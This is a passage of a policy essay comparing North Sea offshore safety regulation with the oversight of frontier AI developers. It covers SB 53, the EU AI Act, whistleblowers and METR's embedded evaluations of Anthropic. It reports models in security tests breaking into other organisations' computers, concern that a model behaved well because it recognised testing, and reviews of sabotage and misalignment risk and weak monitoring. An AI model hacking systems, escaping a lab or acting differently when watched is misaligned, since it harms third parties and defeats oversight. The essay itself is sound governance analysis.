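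Steinzor also thinks the British standards are too lax. HSE's guidance sets a maximum individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, which for a workforce of 200 would mean one death every five years on average. Operators must still reduce risks below this maximum where that is reasonably practicable. In her summary, she says they need to spend no more than $1.5 million to save a life, but the guidance she describes multiplies a £1 million value of life by six, which makes the limit about £6 million. The standard is therefore stricter than her summary suggests.

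Her other main objection is to secrecy. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative may see a complete safety case, so outsiders cannot judge whether HSE was right to accept it.

### What California and the European Union can require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials information about AI developers but little control over them. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

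The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than eight minutes. The law gives officials no power to approve or block a release.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, and has been able to use them against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

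For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, close to the earlier example's middle estimate of the cost of a six-week delay. A developer that considered only money, and thought it might escape the maximum fine, would therefore still gain by releasing on time. It should worry more about the power to withdraw its model. Like a British prohibition notice, withdrawal takes away what the firm gained by hurrying, though only in the European market.

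However, a developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model. An oil operator had to convince HSE that its platform was safe, whereas the Commission has to discover that something is wrong with a model, possibly after millions of people have started using it.

The first real test of these powers may come from the incidents of summer 2026, in which models undergoing security tests broke into other organisations' computers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the security tests. If they are right, the Commission can act only on models that are already on the market, even if a more capable one escapes from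 a laboratory.

European rules have already affected OpenAI's written safety policies. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, but its Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", a closely related risk that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess. OpenAI cannot remove that requirement on its own, whereas it needed no one's permission to drop persuasion from its own policy.

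### Safety representatives and the fear of losing work

The critics wanted workers to have power not only because they were exposed to danger but also because they are on site every day, whereas an inspector may come once a year. Management at the factory Nichols and Armstrong studied had the motto "Safety before Production", according to Whyte, but it also paid bonuses linked to production targets. Workers there needed to be able to stop a machine without losing money or angering a foreman.

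Some of the best-known British evidence that organised workers reduce injuries comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used a 1990 survey of manufacturing workplaces. Where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint safety committee, the injury rate was about half that of workplaces where managers alone decided safety matters.

This does not prove that the committees halved injuries. A well-run company may be more willing to accept a union committee and may also have fewer accidents for other reasons. But other likely biases would make the committees look less effective than they were. Unions are often strongest in dangerous industries, and their representatives may make sure injuries are recorded. The committee members also had union support, so the result may not apply to a committee whose members depend entirely on the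 employer's goodwill.

Offshore workers gained the right to elect safety representatives in 1989. All workers on an installation vote, whether or not they belong to a union, so the representatives do not automatically have a union's support. In 1992 Parliament made it unlawful to dismiss or penalise an offshore worker for acting as a representative.

Whyte says that fear of victimisation historically kept offshore workers from taking a full part in safety. A law against unfair dismissal helps permanent employees more than contractors, who would have to prove why a company had stopped asking for them. Safety representatives also had restricted access to the safety case, which made it hard for them to check whether managers were keeping the promises in it.

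### What AI employees can do

The staff of a frontier developer are in a much stronger position than an offshore contractor because they are scarce, well paid and usually able to find another job quickly. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their influence to bring back their chief executive, and many had a financial interest in doing so. Employees with this much influence can restrain a company, but owning shares in it gives them a reason not to.

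OpenAI also tried to stop former employees from criticising it. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI released former staff from these promises. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, but such a threat can silence people even if the company never acts on it.

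In the same month Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders learn from such a resignation that something may be wrong, but the company also loses a cautious employee. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will tend to be less worried and so less likely to give another warning.

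The law now protects some of these employees. Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the EU, general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act.

California's SB 53 matters because it protects people who report dangers, while ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. But SB 53 covers only certain staff, and it doesn't give them any power to delay a launch. A worker who refuses to open a valve may stop a job, but an AI company can usually replace an engineer who refuses to work on a training run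 without stopping the run.

The two industries also differ in who would be harmed. Most of the likely victims of an accident on a platform work there, so giving the workforce power gives it to the people at risk. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the developer's staff would be in no more danger than anyone else. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that outside scientists would also suffer if people lost control of AI but would gain much less than company employees from going faster. The public is in the same position and has no representative on a developer's safety committee.

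### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators might represent some of these outside interests, since they see a developer's work from within but do not share in its profits. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include technical expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

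EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say that Anthropic had information removed, and whether its conclusions depended on it.

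These terms are better than some earlier ones. For a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model Claude Mythos 5.1 through an outside connection. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers could not tell which sentences Anthropic had changed.

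OpenAI has allowed outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI says outside groups examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. In November 2026, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

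Delaying an assessor's findings can matter as much as deleting them. If an assessor finds a serious fault in a model two weeks before launch and publishes three weeks later, the public learns of it after the model is in use. A right to publish restrains a developer most when the developer knows the findings will appear before release.

### What METR found and what it could not publish

METR has often agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the reasoning behind them. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). But it found several steps in the argument weak, and was concerned that the model might have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. METR was reassured by the weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence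 that did not exist before the release.

METR's October 2026 review was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's Risk Report on models that might pursue their own goals in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

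This last finding is a good argument for embedded evaluation, because a reader of the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did, and only someone who had seen the private version could have warned them. The finding also means that the July assessment of "low risk" is little reassurance about later models, because the main reason for it disappears as models become more capable.

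METR published two further reports on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. METR may have influenced the company, but the order of events does not show that it did.

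The other report estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for more than eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

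METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Anthropic's own benchmark index showed a speedup of 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. At 1.4 times, the company would be well short of the threshold, and at 3 times it would be well past it. Readers will find it hard to judge for themselves because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers speed up.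 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts. Developers could then learn from one another's methods, outside scientists could help set standards, and everyone could see whether an evaluator had done a good job. Without the evidence, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and nobody would know. She accepted that some secrecy was unavoidable.

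In November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

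Anthropic has both a commercial and a safety argument against publication. If its methods for automating research became public, rivals could use them to move faster, which would make the race more dangerous. Byrne's second request largely avoids this objection, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic could then justify refusing only by citing the risk of leaks or by arguing that elected representatives do not need to see what a small non-profit has seen.

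### A check that the developer can withdraw

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline to audit the company.

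METR's published criticisms count against the idea that friendship has silenced it, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to call its host's report far from adequate. But social ties can also affect which questions people ask, and outsiders cannot check this from the answers. The point about staffing is also fair, because two and a half people can investigate one subject in depth but cannot watch everything a company of Anthropic's size is doing.

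The hardest objection to answer is that outside evaluators lack authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and the agency that sends them can punish it. METR's findings can change a company's behaviour only by embarrassing it, persuading its leaders or prompting someone else to use legal powers.

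| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, offshore since the 1992 rules | The complete safety case and the platform | Operation of a platform without an accepted safety case, or any dangerous activity |
| California's authorities | Published frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | Nothing before release |
| European Commission | Documents and models it asks for | Sale of a model in the EU |
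| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, staff and much private data | Nothing |

British safety cases were kept secret from the public, but the inspector who read one could refuse to accept it. At Anthropic, the people who see the most information cannot refuse anything. The European Commission has the power to refuse, but it must first know what information to ask for. METR's unredacted findings would be a good first request.

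An offshore inspector could test whether a valve closed, but an AI evaluator may lack a reliable test even with perfect access and no conflicts of interest. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that some tests cannot be repeated without a model's weights. Results also depend on the software around a model, since a weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one. Cotra thinks that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify.

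### Governments that want to lead in AI

Carson thought the Department of Energy could not police the oil industry properly while the government depended on the industry for fast production. Governments now want AI for economic growth and military strength, and several have made the same institution responsible for promoting industry and for assessing or regulating AI. In 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute inside the department also responsible for attracting AI investment. The American equivalent is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The European Commission enforces the AI Act while planning large computing centres to help European developers catch up.

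The comparison with the North Sea is imperfect because the British and American institutes test models but do not license them, so neither has the power that the Department of Energy held over platforms. Sharing a department with people who promote AI may also help the institutes get access and expert staff. Burgoyne's majority made a similar argument for keeping the oil inspectors near the oil specialists. The conflict would become more serious if either institute gained the power to block a release that its own ministers wanted.

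The Commission does have such a power. It also differs from the Department in that the developers it may soon investigate are American, so restricting them would not obviously damage Europe's own ambitions and might help European competitors. This makes the Commission less likely to be lenient, but it could also make it unfair. The Commission would face a stronger form of Carson's conflict if European industry came to depend on American models, or if a leading developer were European.

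In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, there is already some evidence of a conflict between the government's roles as customer and regulator. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened Anthropic, as a customer, while pressing for fewer restrictions. A government that does this may find it hard to insist on restrictions as a regulator, though it can also press for more outside scrutiny. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, includes a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

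Rivalry between countries makes the problem harder. Amodei wants laws that require embedded evaluators and limit how far AI can speed up its own development, but he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Ministers who share both aims must decide how much delay to accept, as British ministers did when they wanted oil quickly.

A separate regulator could remove part of this conflict, although Woolfson's evidence shows that the department that promotes the industry may keep lobbying for weaker rules. The regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a public authority chose and paid the evaluators and received their full reports, a developer could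 no longer end the arrangement when the findings became inconvenient. The authority would still need the power to act on the findings, and ministers would have to be willing to let it use that power.
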